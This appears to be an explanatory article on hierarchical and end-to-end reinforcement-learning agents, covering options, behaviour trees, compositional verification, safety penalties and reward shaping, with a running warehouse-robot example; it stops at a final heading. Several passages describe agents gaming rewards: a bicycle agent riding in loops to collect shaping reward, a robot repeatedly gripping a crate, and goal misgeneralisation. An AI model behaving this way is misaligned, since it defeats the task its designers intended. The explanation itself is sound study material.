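# Hierarchical, modular and end-to-end control of subgoals in AI agents

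## What are hierarchical, modular and end-to-end agents?

An agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them to pursue a goal. Engineers build agents in two broad ways. A hierarchical agent splits its decisions over two or more levels. An upper level picks a subgoal, which is an intermediate result on the way to the overall goal, and a lower level works towards it. An end-to-end agent uses a single learned rule to go from observation to action, trained as a whole, with no subgoals written in by a designer. "Modular" describes a slightly different property. *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (Colledanchise and Ögren, 2017) uses the word for how far a system can be separated into building blocks and recombined. Hierarchical agents are usually modular too, because their sub-behaviours make natural blocks.

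The choice of architecture matters to anyone who has to predict what an agent will do. A robot with a module labelled RECHARGE looks easier to predict than one controlled by a network of unlabelled weights, but how much easier depends on what one wants to predict.

### States, rewards and policies

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical signal. For example, an imaginary warehouse robot's *state* at any moment consists of its position, its battery charge, whether its gripper holds a crate, and the location of the next ordered crate. Its *actions* are small: move one cell, close the gripper, open it, or charge at the dock. After each action, the robot enters a new state and receives a *reward*, a number that the designer has tied to the outcome. In this example, the reward is 1 whenever a crate lands on the packing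 bench and 0 otherwise. If the battery runs out, the run ends and the robot can earn no more reward.

The *return* is the sum of the rewards from a given step onwards, with later rewards discounted:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.99 and the robot delivers a crate with its 44th action, that crate adds 0.99⁴³, or about 0.65, to the return at the start. A *policy* is a rule that maps the agent's observations to its actions, in general by giving each action a probability. The aim of training is to find a policy with the highest expected return.

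A problem is a *Markov decision process* (MDP) if the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, a 2022 survey from the University of Antwerp, explains that the state must therefore contain everything the agent needs to make a good decision, so the agent can act without memory.

### Options

Each action in an MDP lasts one step. In *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) looked for the smallest extension that would allow courses of action lasting many steps, and chose the *option*. An option is a triple ⟨I, π, β⟩. The initiation set I contains the states in which the agent may start the option. The sub-policy π picks actions while the option runs. The termination function β gives, for each state, the probability that the option stops there and hands control back.

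The paper's example is a robot that docks with its charger. The sub-policy covers only states in which the charger is in sight, and β equals 1 both when the robot has docked and when it has left those states. An option can therefore end in success or failure, and the formalism treats both endings the same way. A single action also counts as an option, with β equal to 1 everywhere, so an agent can choose between a long behaviour and a single step.

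The warehouse robot has three options:

| Option | May start when | Sub-policy | Stops when |
|---|---|---|---|
| FETCH | the gripper is empty | drive to the ordered crate and grip it | the gripper holds the crate |
| CARRY | the gripper holds a crate | drive to the packing bench and let go | the gripper is empty |
| RECHARGE | the charge is below 100 per cent | drive to the dock and draw current | the charge reaches 100 per cent |

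The robot chooses among its options with a *gate*, which is any rule, fixed or learned, that selects the sub-policy or module to act now. Sutton and colleagues write it as μ, a policy over options. This robot's gate selects RECHARGE if the charge is below 30 per cent, otherwise CARRY if the gripper holds a crate, and otherwise FETCH. The gate runs only when an option has stopped.

In one run, the robot starts with an empty gripper and 60 per cent charge, and each action away from the dock uses one percentage point. The gate picks FETCH. The robot reaches the shelf in eighteen moves and closes its gripper with a nineteenth action, which leaves 41 per cent. FETCH stops and the gate picks CARRY. Twelve steps later the charge falls to 29 per cent, below the gate's threshold, but CARRY continues because the gate is idle until it ends. After thirteen more steps, the robot has put the crate on the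 bench and collected its reward, with 16 per cent charge left. The gate then picks RECHARGE. The robot takes six moves to reach the dock and charges for eighteen steps at five points each. At step 68 the battery is full and the gate picks FETCH again.

### Why choosing among options is a semi-Markov problem

At the level of the gate, the 68 actions reduce to three decisions, made at steps 0, 19 and 44. An ordinary MDP doesn't represent the unequal gaps between these decisions. A *semi-Markov decision process* allows a variable and random amount of time to pass between one decision and the next.

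Sutton and colleagues show that any MDP with a fixed set of options that the agent always runs to completion is a semi-Markov decision process. Such a process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and, for each pair of state and action, an expected discounted reward and a joint probability distribution over the next state and the time taken to reach it. The states are those of the MDP, and the options serve as the actions. An option's sub-policy and termination function depend only on what has happened since the option began, so the option and its starting state determine its expected discounted reward and the joint distribution over its end state and duration.

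The result makes it possible to model a whole option. The first part of the model is the expected discounted reward while the option runs. The second is a weight for each possible end state s′, equal to the sum over all durations k of p(s′, k)γᵏ, where p(s′, k) is the probability of stopping in s′ after k steps. In the run above, FETCH earns nothing and ends at the shelf with weight 0.99¹⁹, about 0.83. CARRY, starting from the shelf, earns a discounted reward of 0.99²⁴, about 0.79. The product is 0.65, the same figure as before, calculated from two option models instead of 44 individual steps.

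Sutton and colleagues measured how much options speed up planning in a small grid world of four rooms. They used eight ready-made options, each leading from anywhere in a room to one of its two hallways, and a planning method that updates the estimated value of every state in repeated sweeps. With single moves, correct values spread from the goal by one cell per sweep, while with the hallway options every state had an accurate value after two sweeps. When they then put the goal in the middle of a room, planning with the hallway options alone could never fully solve the task because no option ends there, so single moves had to be added back.

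So the available options limit what the agent can achieve, whereas single actions can, in principle, always do as well as any options. The theorem also depends on the semi-Markov description, which fails once options can be interrupted or the agent blends several sub-policies to produce one action, as Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025) point out in their survey *Discovering Temporal Structure*.

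### The family of layered designs

Layered control is older than options. In *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, Brooks (1986) argued for dividing a robot's software by behaviour, rather than into sensing, planning and motor control as was usual. His *subsumption architecture* starts with a complete control system that only avoids contact with objects. The builder debugs this layer and never alters it again. The next layer makes the robot wander, the one after that makes it head for distant places that look reachable, and so on up to a layer that reasons about how other objects behave. A higher layer acts by suppressing normal signals in the layer below and substituting its own, while the lower layer keeps running. Layers can work on separate goals at the same time, and no module within a layer is in charge of the others.

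Colledanchise and Ögren describe a simplified subsumption design as a ranked list of controllers, in which the highest-ranked controller currently requesting control of the motors gets it. Their example puts "Stop if Overheated" above "Recharge if Needed" above "Do Other Tasks". If the warehouse robot were rebuilt this way with RECHARGE on top, RECHARGE would take control of the wheels twelve steps after CARRY begins, while the crate is still in the gripper.

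A *behaviour tree* does the same job with more structure. Game developers invented it for computer-controlled characters, and roboticists later adopted it. A signal called a tick runs from the root of the tree towards the leaves at a set frequency, and each node that receives it returns success, failure or "running" to its parent. A Sequence node ticks its children from left to right until one fails or is still running. A Fallback node ticks its children in the same order until one succeeds or is still running. Because every tick starts at the root, the tree keeps rechecking its conditions while an action is under way. In a finite state machine, the older alternative, each state specifies which states can follow it, so n behaviours that can all follow one another need n(n − 1) transitions. In a behaviour tree, control returns to the parent node, much as a function returns to its caller, and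 the parent determines what runs next. The designer can therefore replace a subtree without changing the rest.

*Task-network planning* makes most choices before the robot sets off. The planner receives a sequence of tasks and decomposes the compound ones, such as "deliver the order", until only directly executable actions remain (*Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle*, 2026). It does this using recipes called methods, each of which has preconditions. In *Formalisms for Robotic Mission Specification and Execution*, Filippone, Pettinari and Pelliccione (2026) draw one mission (find a ball, pick it up, place it) in several notations, all of which include a check for whether the ball is close. The behaviour tree can repeat this check at each tick, while the task network uses it to select a method when the planner builds the plan. Robots that use task networks can still repair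 a plan during execution if conditions change.

In a *manager-worker* system, both levels learn. Dayan and Hinton (1992), in *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, trained a chain of managers in a maze. Each manager learned to set tasks for the level below, which learned to carry them out. Under reward hiding, one of the paper's two key principles, a manager must reward its sub-manager for carrying out a command whether or not the command served the level above the manager. A worker sent to aisle 7 earns its reward for reaching aisle 7, even if the crate is in aisle 9. This is a *pseudo-reward*, a reward for reaching a subgoal that is separate from the reward for the whole task. Later feudal networks keep just two levels. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) describes a manager that works on an abstract version of the state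 and sets long-term goals, and a worker that sees the state directly and chooses the actions.

### What the designer fixes and what training supplies

For the purpose of prediction, these designs fall roughly on one scale, based on whether a designer or a training process supplies the list of subgoals, the sub-policies, the gate and the stopping rule.

| Design | List of subgoals | Sub-policies | Gate | Stopping rule |
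|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsumption; behaviour trees | designer | designer | designer | designer |
| Task-network planning | designer | designer | search over the designer's methods | designer |
| Options in the four-room grid | designer | designer | learned | designer |
| MAXQ | designer | learned | learned | designer |
| Manager and worker | learned manager | learned | learned manager | usually designer |
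| Option discovery, in its fullest form | learned | learned | learned | learned |
| End-to-end policy | none | one policy for everything | none | none |

The rows give the typical case, but there are exceptions. Researchers have trained parts of behaviour trees, for instance, and *A Review of Symbolic, Subsymbolic and Hybrid Methods for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) mentions methods that learn task networks from data because writing the networks by hand takes so long. In MAXQ, a scheme from 1998, the designer specifies a hierarchy of subtasks and the agent learns a policy for each one. A mixture can also occur within one column. In hierarchies of abstract machines, as Klissarov and colleagues describe them, the designer writes a partial program. The program might require the agent to carry whatever it has picked up to a door, but let the agent learn which object to pick up.

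The warehouse robot, as described, belongs in the top row of the table, and training more of its parts moves it down. If the gate is trained on deliveries, whatever pattern of recharging earns the most reward replaces the 30 per cent threshold. If the sub-policies are trained too, FETCH becomes whatever behaviour its pseudo-reward has favoured. If training also supplies the subgoals and stopping rules, the learned options are not guaranteed to stay distinct or last longer than one step. A language model that writes a plan and hands the steps to other programs also belongs on this scale, with a new list of subgoals for each task.

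At the far end, the robot takes in a camera image and a battery reading and outputs wheel commands. The Antwerp survey cites programs trained in a similar way, which learned to play classic Atari games above human level directly from pixels. Such a robot may well drive to the dock when its battery runs low, since a flat battery would stop its deliveries, but no part of it is labelled RECHARGE. It could still have subgoals. Klissarov and colleagues allow that a single monolithic network can encode options implicitly in its weights, and they argue that the learning algorithm, not the architecture, makes an agent hierarchical. The bottom row of the table therefore records only what the designer has imposed, and training may have produced subgoals that it doesn't show.

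### Four tests of predictable goal pursuit

"Predictable" can mean at least four things when people say it of an agent with goals:

1. *Readable subgoal*: an observer can tell which subgoal is active now.
2. *Foreseeable end*: an observer can forecast the state in which the current behaviour will end.
3. *Repeatability*: repeated runs from the same start agree with one another.
4. *Constancy*: the agent pursues the same goal when conditions change.

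A design can pass one of these tests and fail another, depending partly on what the observer can see. An engineer with access to the gate can read the active option from a log, as is usually the case with layered designs. *Design and Evaluation of an Assisted Programming Interface for Behavior Trees* (2026), for example, counts readability, which lets people analyse and check a tree, as a strong advantage over black-box neural networks. A bystander in the aisle cannot always tell which option is active because, as Sutton and colleagues note, two options may call for different actions in the same state. With a crate in its gripper and 28 per cent charge, the warehouse robot heads for the bench under CARRY and for the dock under RECHARGE. Until it turns, even complete knowledge of its state does not reveal which option it is following. In Brooks's architecture there may be no single active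 goal to identify, since several layers can pursue their goals at once.

Knowing an agent's subgoal does not settle where its behaviour will end. An option model predicts the endpoint, and how precise that prediction can be depends on the option's stopping rule. If the RECHARGE option runs to its end, it stops with the agent at the dock and the battery full. Some learned systems instead give an option a constant chance of stopping at every step, say one in twenty. Such an option lasts twenty steps on average and can stop anywhere along its route.

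Repeatability depends on the level of detail. In the four-room grid, each move goes the wrong way one time in three, so two runs of the same hallway option seldom pass through the same cells. Nearly all runs still end in the same hallway, which means the subgoal is repeatable even though the actions are not. A deterministic end-to-end policy in a deterministic simulator repeats every step exactly, but it has no subgoal that an observer can read.

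Keeping a goal constant can even make it harder to foresee how a subgoal will end. Colledanchise and Ögren describe a robot that is taking a ball to a bin when another agent removes the ball from its hand and puts it on the floor. At the next tick the condition "Ball Close" fails, so the robot stops approaching the bin and goes back for the ball. Its goal of getting the ball into the bin never changed, and anyone watching the tree could read the active node throughout, but a forecast that the approach would end at the bin would have been wrong. When a robot instead executes a finished plan without checking conditions, each step is easy to read and foresee, but if someone has moved the crate it is meant to pick up, the gripper misses it.

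Training can make a sub-policy's goal harder to identify. Suppose the robot learned FETCH in a warehouse where the ordered crates always stood along the north wall. The sub-policy may have learned to drive to the north wall rather than to the crates, and it would pass every test in that warehouse. If the crates were moved to the south side, the gate would still output FETCH and the robot would still drive smoothly to the north wall on every run. An observer who trusted the label would be wrong about the goal. This is *goal misgeneralisation*, the competent pursuit, in new conditions, of a goal other than the one training was meant to instil.

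## Why would a hierarchy make an agent's behaviour easier to predict?

The label FETCH records what a designer intended, which isn't enough to predict behaviour. Suppose an engineer has tested the sub-policy and knows which states it may start from, which states it should end in, and how often it gets from one to the other. If she has the same information about every module, she might hope to predict how the whole robot will perform without running it. The compositional argument is that if every part meets its specification and the parts are joined correctly, the whole meets a specification of its own. Much of engineering works this way. An end-to-end policy has no parts with specifications, so an engineer can only test it whole.

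### A floor under the whole

*Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Neary, Verginis and colleagues, 2021) applied the argument to reinforcement learning, and *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (Neary, Samyal and colleagues, 2023) added a full proof. The parts, called subsystems, are options with entry states, exit states and a time limit. Each subsystem's specification is a single number p, the minimum probability with which its policy must reach an exit state within the time limit from every entry state.

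Subsystems are "joined correctly" if, for any two of them, either all of the first's exit states are entry states of the second or none are. Whether the second can start after the first therefore doesn't depend on which exit state the first finishes in.

With these definitions, the engineer can replace the environment with a much smaller model. Each state of this high-level model is a group of environment states in which the same subsystems can start, apart from two additional states for goal and failure. Running a subsystem leads to the next group with probability p and to failure with probability 1 − p. If every p is a true lower bound on the subsystem's chance of success, the real system reaches its goal at least as often as the model predicts. This theorem holds for any gate that chooses among the subsystems.

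The proof works through the subsystems on a route in order. Any state the first subsystem ends in is an entry state of the second, so the second subsystem's bound applies to it. The same holds for each later subsystem, so the bounds along a fixed route can be multiplied. The subtasks need not be statistically independent, because each bound already covers the worst entry state that an earlier subsystem could produce.

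If the warehouse robot's three options, FETCH, CARRY and RECHARGE, each succeed with probability at least 0.98 from every state in which they can start, a full round succeeds with probability at least 0.98³, or about 0.941. This lower bound falls quickly as more options are chained together. For twenty options it is only about 0.67, and raising it to 0.95 would require each to succeed with probability about 0.997. The forecast also covers only where the robot ends up, not its path.

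### The labyrinth

Neary and colleagues tried the method in a simulated labyrinth with lava in some of its rooms. The system had to get from one corner to another with a probability of at least 0.95, although each action had a 10 per cent chance of being replaced by a different one. It had twelve subsystems, each for a particular stretch of the labyrinth.

An optimiser first calculated the lowest subtask success probabilities that would give an overall success rate of 0.95. It selected the shortest route, which used four subsystems and passed through the lava rooms. The subsystem for the upper lava room needed a success rate of 0.97 but had reached only 0.88 at its limit of 500,000 training steps, because random slips kept pushing the agent into the lava. The algorithm entered 0.88 in the model, dropped the route, and began training five subsystems that led around the lava. With these, the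 system's success rate passed 0.95. The model's predictions stayed close to the measured success rate of the whole system throughout.

In a later experiment, the researchers built four labyrinths from the same six rooms. Before running the system in the fourth, they had already trained every subsystem the route required, and they used the model to predict that the system would meet its target. The compositional argument is most useful in cases like this, because it gives a success rate for an untested task.

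The theorem requires the model to use the success rate from the worst entry state, but Neary and colleagues estimated each rate from 300 runs that began in randomly drawn entry states. This gives an average, which one rare bad state hardly changes. The estimates also have sampling error, with a standard error of about 0.01 for 300 runs at a true rate of 0.97. Neary and colleagues describe the estimates as rough but sufficient for high-level decisions. That seems right for choosing a route, but a guarantee to someone working beside the robot would need stronger evidence.

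### What happens at the handover

Suppose FETCH counts as successful whenever the gripper holds the crate, but in a tenth of its successful runs the gripper holds the crate by one corner. Nobody has tested CARRY from that state, where it succeeds only half the time. CARRY's success rate falls to 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.932, and the rate for the whole round to 0.98 × 0.932 × 0.98, or about 0.895.

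Both modules would still pass every test that they passed before. FETCH ends with a crate in the gripper, and CARRY still achieves 0.98 from the states in which engineers tested it. But it is no longer true that CARRY works from every state in which FETCH can end. The guarantee depends on the handover conditions, and tests that cover only the modules will miss them.

*Adversarial Skill Chaining for Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation via Terminal State Regularization* (2021) reports that learned skills often fail in sequence because one skill ends in a state that the next never met in training. It adds a reward for ending each skill close to states from which the next one succeeds. This may not be enough, because according to *Value-Informed Skill Chaining for Policy Learning of Long-Horizon Tasks with Surgical Robot* (2023), the end states can drift further from the expected ones at each transition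 until a later skill fails. This drift doesn't contradict the theorem, but it shows how hard the premise is to satisfy when engineers have to learn the entry sets from data.

Nouri, Mohammadi and Cruz (2026), in *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation*, tested skills both alone and in sequence. Their simulated robot arm reaches for a cube, grasps it and lifts it, and they trained each later skill from states in which the previous one had ended successfully. Tested alone, the three skills succeeded 97.8, 94.0 and 98.7 per cent of the time, and multiplying these rates gives a forecast of 90.7 per cent for the whole chain. The chain succeeded in 85.8 per cent of 450 runs, about five points below the forecast, though variation between training runs could account for the gap. Within the chain, the skills' success rates were 95.6, 91.2 and 98.5 per cent. These rates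 can't be used as a forecast, because they always multiply to the chain's own rate, but they are useful for finding where the chain fails. The grasp accounted for 38 of the 64 failures.

An end-to-end policy for the same task had a higher mean success rate than the chain, 0.914, but its results varied more over fifteen training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.253 against 0.103 for the chain. Its worst run never succeeded, while the worst chain had a success rate of 0.667. This is weak evidence that the hierarchy made the outcome of training easier to predict, because the single failed run accounts for nearly all of the wider spread, and the other fourteen averaged 0.98. The chain also had separate rewards for each stage and a scripted routine for closing the gripper.

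### Safe Option-Critic

Jain, Khetarpal and Precup (2021) make a similar compositional argument about safety in *Safe option-critic*. They suggest that if every part of a hierarchy respects the safety conditions, the whole hierarchy will automatically behave safely. Their method extends option-critic, an algorithm that learns sub-policies and stopping rules from reward without subgoals from a designer. They count behaviour as safe if it avoids states where the outcomes of actions are highly uncertain.

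To measure uncertainty they use the temporal-difference error δ. This is the reward just received plus the discounted value of what comes next, minus the value that the agent had expected. Once the agent's estimates have settled, δ averages zero, so the mean of δ² equals its variance. Training then maximises

J = E[ Q(s₀, w₀) − ψ · E[δ² | s₀, w₀] ]

where Q(s₀, w₀) is the expected return from the initial state s₀ under the first option w₀, and ψ sets the weight of the penalty. In their derivation, the penalty alters only the sub-policies. The stopping rules and the gate continue to learn from return alone, on the assumption that each option takes care of its own safety.

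They first tested this in a four-room grid with a patch of ice on one of the routes. Each step on the ice brought a random reward with mean 0 and standard deviation 15, while ordinary cells paid exactly 0 and the goal paid 50. Ice therefore cost nothing on average, and the unpenalised agent used both hallways about equally. With ψ at 0.1, the agent mostly took the hallway without ice, and its return varied less between trials. They then moved to three Atari games, with these scores after training (standard deviations in brackets):

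| Game | No penalty | Best penalty tried | ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pacman | 2,285 (757) | 2,711 (599) | 0.10 |
| Amidar | 761 (204) | 925 (212) | 0.10 |
| Q*Bert | 16,881 (6,107) | 17,642 (3,347) | 0.05 |

Scores rose in all three games and became steadier in two. The weight has to be chosen carefully, since at ψ = 0.25 the Q*Bert score fell sharply to 298.

A penalty on surprise can therefore make an agent's returns steadier, but the experiments barely test whether safe parts make a safe whole. The penalty applies only to the first state and first option of a run. *Safe Option-Critic* (Jain, Khetarpal and Precup, 2018), the earlier version of the work, lists extending it to the rest of the trajectory as a future step. Every option may also start in any state, so every pair of options formally satisfies the joining rule, but only because the entry sets exclude nothing. The learned behaviour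 also weighs against the claim that the whole is safe because its parts are. When Jain and colleagues plotted the four options separately, each was safe in only part of the grid, and the combined policy looked more reasonable than any single option, so some of the safety must have come from the gate, which the penalty did not apply to.

Uncertainty is also an imperfect measure of danger. If the robot falls every time it goes down a certain staircase, the agent learns to predict the fall and is no longer uncertain about it, so only the ordinary reward can keep the robot away.

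### Safe alone, unsafe in sequence

The warehouse robot's battery provides a simple counterexample. Suppose the robot starts a delivery with 49 per cent charge. FETCH uses 19 points, leaving 30 per cent. The gate selects RECHARGE only when the charge is below 30 per cent, so it selects CARRY, which uses 25 points and delivers the crate with 5 per cent left. RECHARGE then needs six moves to reach the dock, but the battery runs out after five. FETCH and CARRY each finished before the battery ran out, and RECHARGE would pass any test that started with enough charge to reach the dock.

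Designers can fix this by adding the requirements of later options to the specifications of earlier ones. RECHARGE must start from the bench with at least 7 per cent charge, so CARRY must start from the shelf with at least 32 per cent, and FETCH must start with at least 51 per cent. What counts as safe for FETCH now depends on what the robot will do two options later, and all three numbers change if the dock moves.

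Methods that score a whole option for safety can leave the same gap. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, start from the example of a car accelerating towards a green light, which is safe now but leaves too little room to brake if the light turns red. Their shield, an override that makes unsafe options less likely, multiplies the safety probabilities of all the steps in an option, so it catches dangers that a one-step check would miss. But the product covers only the steps within that option. If "drive to the junction" ends with the car at high speed, it scores no worse than if the car were crawling, and any later crash counts against the next option. By then every available option may be dangerous, and the shield can only shift probability among them. The omission mattered little on the larger of their two test maps,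 where the agent carries no momentum from one step to the next, and violations fell almost to zero when safety estimates were learned beforehand.

A system that switches between safe controllers stays safe if they all protect the same region. A set of states is *forward-invariant* under a controller if the system, once inside, never leaves it. If every controller keeps the same set invariant, the system stays inside it whatever order they run in. *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes* (2026) tests such a design, with all controllers drawn from one safe construction. Across 40 runs of each of four policies, the worst tilt stayed between 0.314 and 0.328 radians, or about 18 to 19 degrees. One of those policies picked controllers at random and switched 987 times on average. Its return was much worse than the more orderly policies' returns, so an observer could have predicted the limits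 of the tilt but not how well the system would perform.

### Ruling behaviour out in advance

A designer can also make an agent more predictable by forbidding some behaviours. *Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchies of Machines* (Parr and Russell, 1997) does this with partial programs called machines. Each internal state of a machine either takes an action, calls another machine, stops and returns control, or leaves a choice open. The agent learns only at the open choices. A machine with the instruction "repeatedly choose right or down" removes every policy that ever chooses up or left. Even in a grid of ten cells, this cuts the number of deterministic policies from 1,048,576 to 1,024.

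We can know that a trained agent follows such a rule without testing it, because the program never offers it the forbidden choice. Parr and Russell also prove that, in a finite problem, their learning algorithm converges to the best policy the machine allows. They tried it in a maze of about 3,600 states. The top machine chose a direction, the next chose one of four ways of getting past obstacles, and the lowest made the moves. Ordinary learning needed 9,000,000 iterations to match the restricted learner's performance after 270,000. Parr and Russell attribute the gain to the knowledge built into the machines. Neary and colleagues give a similar caution about their labyrinth, where an end-to-end agent needed about thirty million training steps and their compositional system needed fewer than two million. They call the comparison unfair because only the compositional system knew the entry and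 exit conditions.

The restriction applies only to the agent's choices, so the excluded outcomes can still occur. In Parr and Russell's maze, one move in five is at a right angle to the intended direction. A robot that only chooses right or down will therefore sometimes move up or left.

A permitted behaviour can still fail. One of the machines for getting past obstacles makes the robot follow the wall, and an obstacle that is hollow on the side facing the robot will trap it. The agent has to learn to back away instead, and the program doesn't ensure that it will. The rule may also exclude the best policy along with the bad ones, and the agent then converges to a worse policy than it could have learned without the rule.

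The agent's remaining choices depend on its training. A program that confined the warehouse robot to marked aisles would do so regardless of how engineers had trained FETCH. But if FETCH had learned to head for the north wall instead of the crate, the robot would follow the marked aisles to the wall.

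## Do an agent's subgoals serve its overall goal?

A module can fail by missing its subgoal, or by reaching it in a state that the next module can't handle. It can also meet its specification and still make the whole task go worse. This happens when training rewards the module only for reaching its subgoal, because it then pursues that subgoal whether or not doing so helps the overall task.

### Rewarding obedience

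In Dayan and Hinton's feudal learning, a manager sets subgoals for a worker. Under a rule called reward hiding, the worker is rewarded for reaching its subgoal even if the subgoal was a mistake, and earns nothing if it misses the subgoal but still achieves the manager's goal. For example, if the manager's goal is to find a crate and it sends the worker to aisle 7, the worker earns nothing for wandering into aisle 9 and finding the crate there.

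Managers give mostly bad orders early in training. If they rewarded workers only when the whole system succeeded, the workers would learn almost nothing until the system happened to reach the goal. Reward hiding instead rewards workers for following orders whether or not the system succeeds, so they can become good at moving around before then. A second principle, information hiding, means that a worker isn't told its manager's task. This keeps the worker's learning problem small, but the worker also can't tell a bad order from a good one.

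Dayan and Hinton compared their feudal system with ordinary single-level learning in a maze of 32 by 32 squares. The feudal system was slower at first, because it wasted many moves that carried out no order, but later it learned much faster. When they moved the goal, the system was slow to stop searching in the old place, but it then explored efficiently because the workers had already learned to get around the maze. They had made little effort to tune either system, so the size of the difference means little. They also found squares where the trained agent moved north although south was better, and they attributed this to how they had divided the maze. They note that a worker with access to the task two levels up could sometimes do better by bypassing its manager.

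Achieving the overall goal therefore depends entirely on the managers learning which orders are worth giving, because the workers will carry out a useless order as competently as a useful one.

### Two standards of optimality

Dietterich (2000) formalised this question in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*. In MAXQ, the designer defines each subtask by the states in which it ends, the actions or smaller subtasks it may use, and a pseudo-reward for ending in each of those states. During training, the subtask's policy maximises the overall task's reward until the subtask ends, plus this pseudo-reward. Dietterich usually set the pseudo-reward to 0 if the subtask ended successfully and to a large penalty, such as −100, if it did not.

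He then distinguished two standards:

- A policy is *hierarchically optimal* if it collects the highest reward of all policies that the given hierarchy allows.
- A policy is *recursively optimal* if each subtask's policy is the best by that subtask's own measure, given the policies of the subtasks below it.

Neither standard guarantees the best possible behaviour, because the hierarchy may rule it out. Klissarov and colleagues give the example that a ready-made skill for opening doors may fail on a stuck door that needs an unusual push and jiggle.

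To see how the standards differ, suppose a robot is in a room with two doors and every step costs 1, without discounting.

| Exit | Steps to the door | Steps from the door to the goal | Whole trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near door | 3 | 12 | 15 |
| Far door | 5 | 6 | 11 |

The robot has one option for leaving the room, with a pseudo-reward of 0 at both doors, and a second option for reaching the goal from outside. Under the first option's reward, leaving by the near door scores −3 and leaving by the far door scores −5, so the option learns to use the near door. The whole trip then scores −15, when going through the far door would score −11. The policy is recursively optimal but not hierarchically optimal. More training won't help, because the option is already optimal for its own reward. The gate can't correct the problem either, because it has only one option for leaving the room. Unlike in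 goal misgeneralisation, the option has learned exactly the goal it was given.

Dietterich's own example is a similar maze, where the goal is 2 moves from the upper door and 6 from the lower door. The recursively optimal policy chooses the wrong door wherever the lower door is nearer by fewer than four moves. He says earlier researchers missed the problem because each of their subtasks could end in only one state.

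The obvious fix is to set the pseudo-reward at each door to the value of the rest of the task from there. With −12 at the near door and −6 at the far one, the option's totals are −15 for the near door and −11 for the far one, so it takes the far door. The numbers needn't be exact, because any pseudo-reward that favours the far door by more than 2 gives the same choice. But the designer has to know roughly how the rest of the task will go, which is a large part of what the agent was supposed to learn. Dietterich describes a method by Dean and Lin (1995) that starts from guesses, solves the subtasks, corrects the guesses and repeats. It converges to a hierarchically optimal policy, though solving the subtasks repeatedly isn't always quicker than solving the whole problem without a hierarchy.

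Alternatively, the designer can write two options, one for each door, and let the gate learn which to use. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) suggests passing the relevant facts to the subtask as parameters instead. An option that receives the destination along with the order to leave can learn a different exit for each destination.

All of these fixes lose some of the subtask's advantages. Dietterich accepts the weaker standard because it lets the agent solve a subtask without considering its context and then reuse the solution. In his example, a taxi fetches a passenger and drives to a destination, which gives 500 possible states. The subtask of driving to a given stop depends only on the taxi's square and the stop, which gives 100 combinations, and the agent can use the same solution for both fetching and delivering the passenger.

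An option that doesn't depend on context is also easier to predict. An engineer who has tested "leave the room by the shortest way" knows which door the robot will use, wherever it is going next. If the choice of door depends on the rest of the trip, she has to know that too. In this example, the more predictable option serves the overall goal less well.

### Rewarding progress without moving the goal

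Designers often add small rewards for progress to speed up learning, a practice called *reward shaping*. The agent may then learn to collect these rewards without completing the task. Randløv and Alstrøm reported in 1998 that an agent learning to ride a bicycle, with a reward for progress towards its goal, learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward repeatedly. Similarly, if the warehouse robot earned 0.1 each time it gripped a crate, it could learn to keep picking up the same crate and putting it down.

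Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which added rewards are harmless. The designer chooses a *potential* Φ, a number for each state that expresses how promising it is. A move from state s to state s′ then earns the extra reward

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where a is the action. If Φ is 0.1 whenever the gripper holds a crate and 0 otherwise, the robot gains about 0.1 by gripping the crate and loses 0.1 by letting go, so the trick no longer pays.

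Potential-based shaping preserves the set of optimal policies because the extra rewards cancel along a route. The agent gains a state's potential, Φ, on entering it and loses it on leaving, so over T steps the discounted extra rewards sum to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the potential is zero at the end of the task, every route from the same start receives the same extra total, −Φ(s₀), and their ranking can't change. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the whole reward, any other addition may make a worse policy optimal unless one knows more about the problem. The guarantee covers only optimal policies, so an agent that is still learning may behave quite differently with shaping than without it.

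For the two doors, let Φ be minus the number of steps still to go on the best route, so that it is −11 at the start, −12 at the near door, −6 at the far door and 0 at the goal. With γ at 1, the whole trip then scores as follows:

| Route | Task reward | Shaping up to the door | Shaping after the door | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near door | −15 | −1 | +12 | −4 |
| Far door | −11 | +5 | +6 | 0 |

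Both routes receive 11 in shaping reward, so the far door is still better by 4. An agent trained on the whole trip would have preferred the far door without shaping, but shaping gives it a useful signal at the door, before it reaches the goal.

An option that stops at the door collects only the first part of the shaping. It scores −3 − 1 = −4 at the near door and −5 + 5 = 0 at the far one, so it now takes the far door. Shaping has repaired the option by changing its optimal policy, because the potentials at the doors are not zero and act as pseudo-rewards for ending there. The theorem doesn't explain this repair, since it says that optimal policies stay the same. If the designer had set the potentials at the doors to zero, treating each door as the end of a separate task, the theorem would have applied to the option, which would still have preferred the near door.

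The difference matters when the potential is wrong. Suppose the designer underestimates the length of the route from the near door and gives that door a potential of −4. An agent trained to the optimum on the whole trip still takes the far door, but the option compares −3 − 4 = −7 with −5 − 6 = −11 and goes back to the near one. Shaping is therefore safe even with poor guesses, as long as some part of the agent learns from the return of the whole task and is free to choose the route. When a sub-policy stops at its subgoal, the quality of its choice depends on the accuracy of the guess.

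### Subtasks that keep the task's reward

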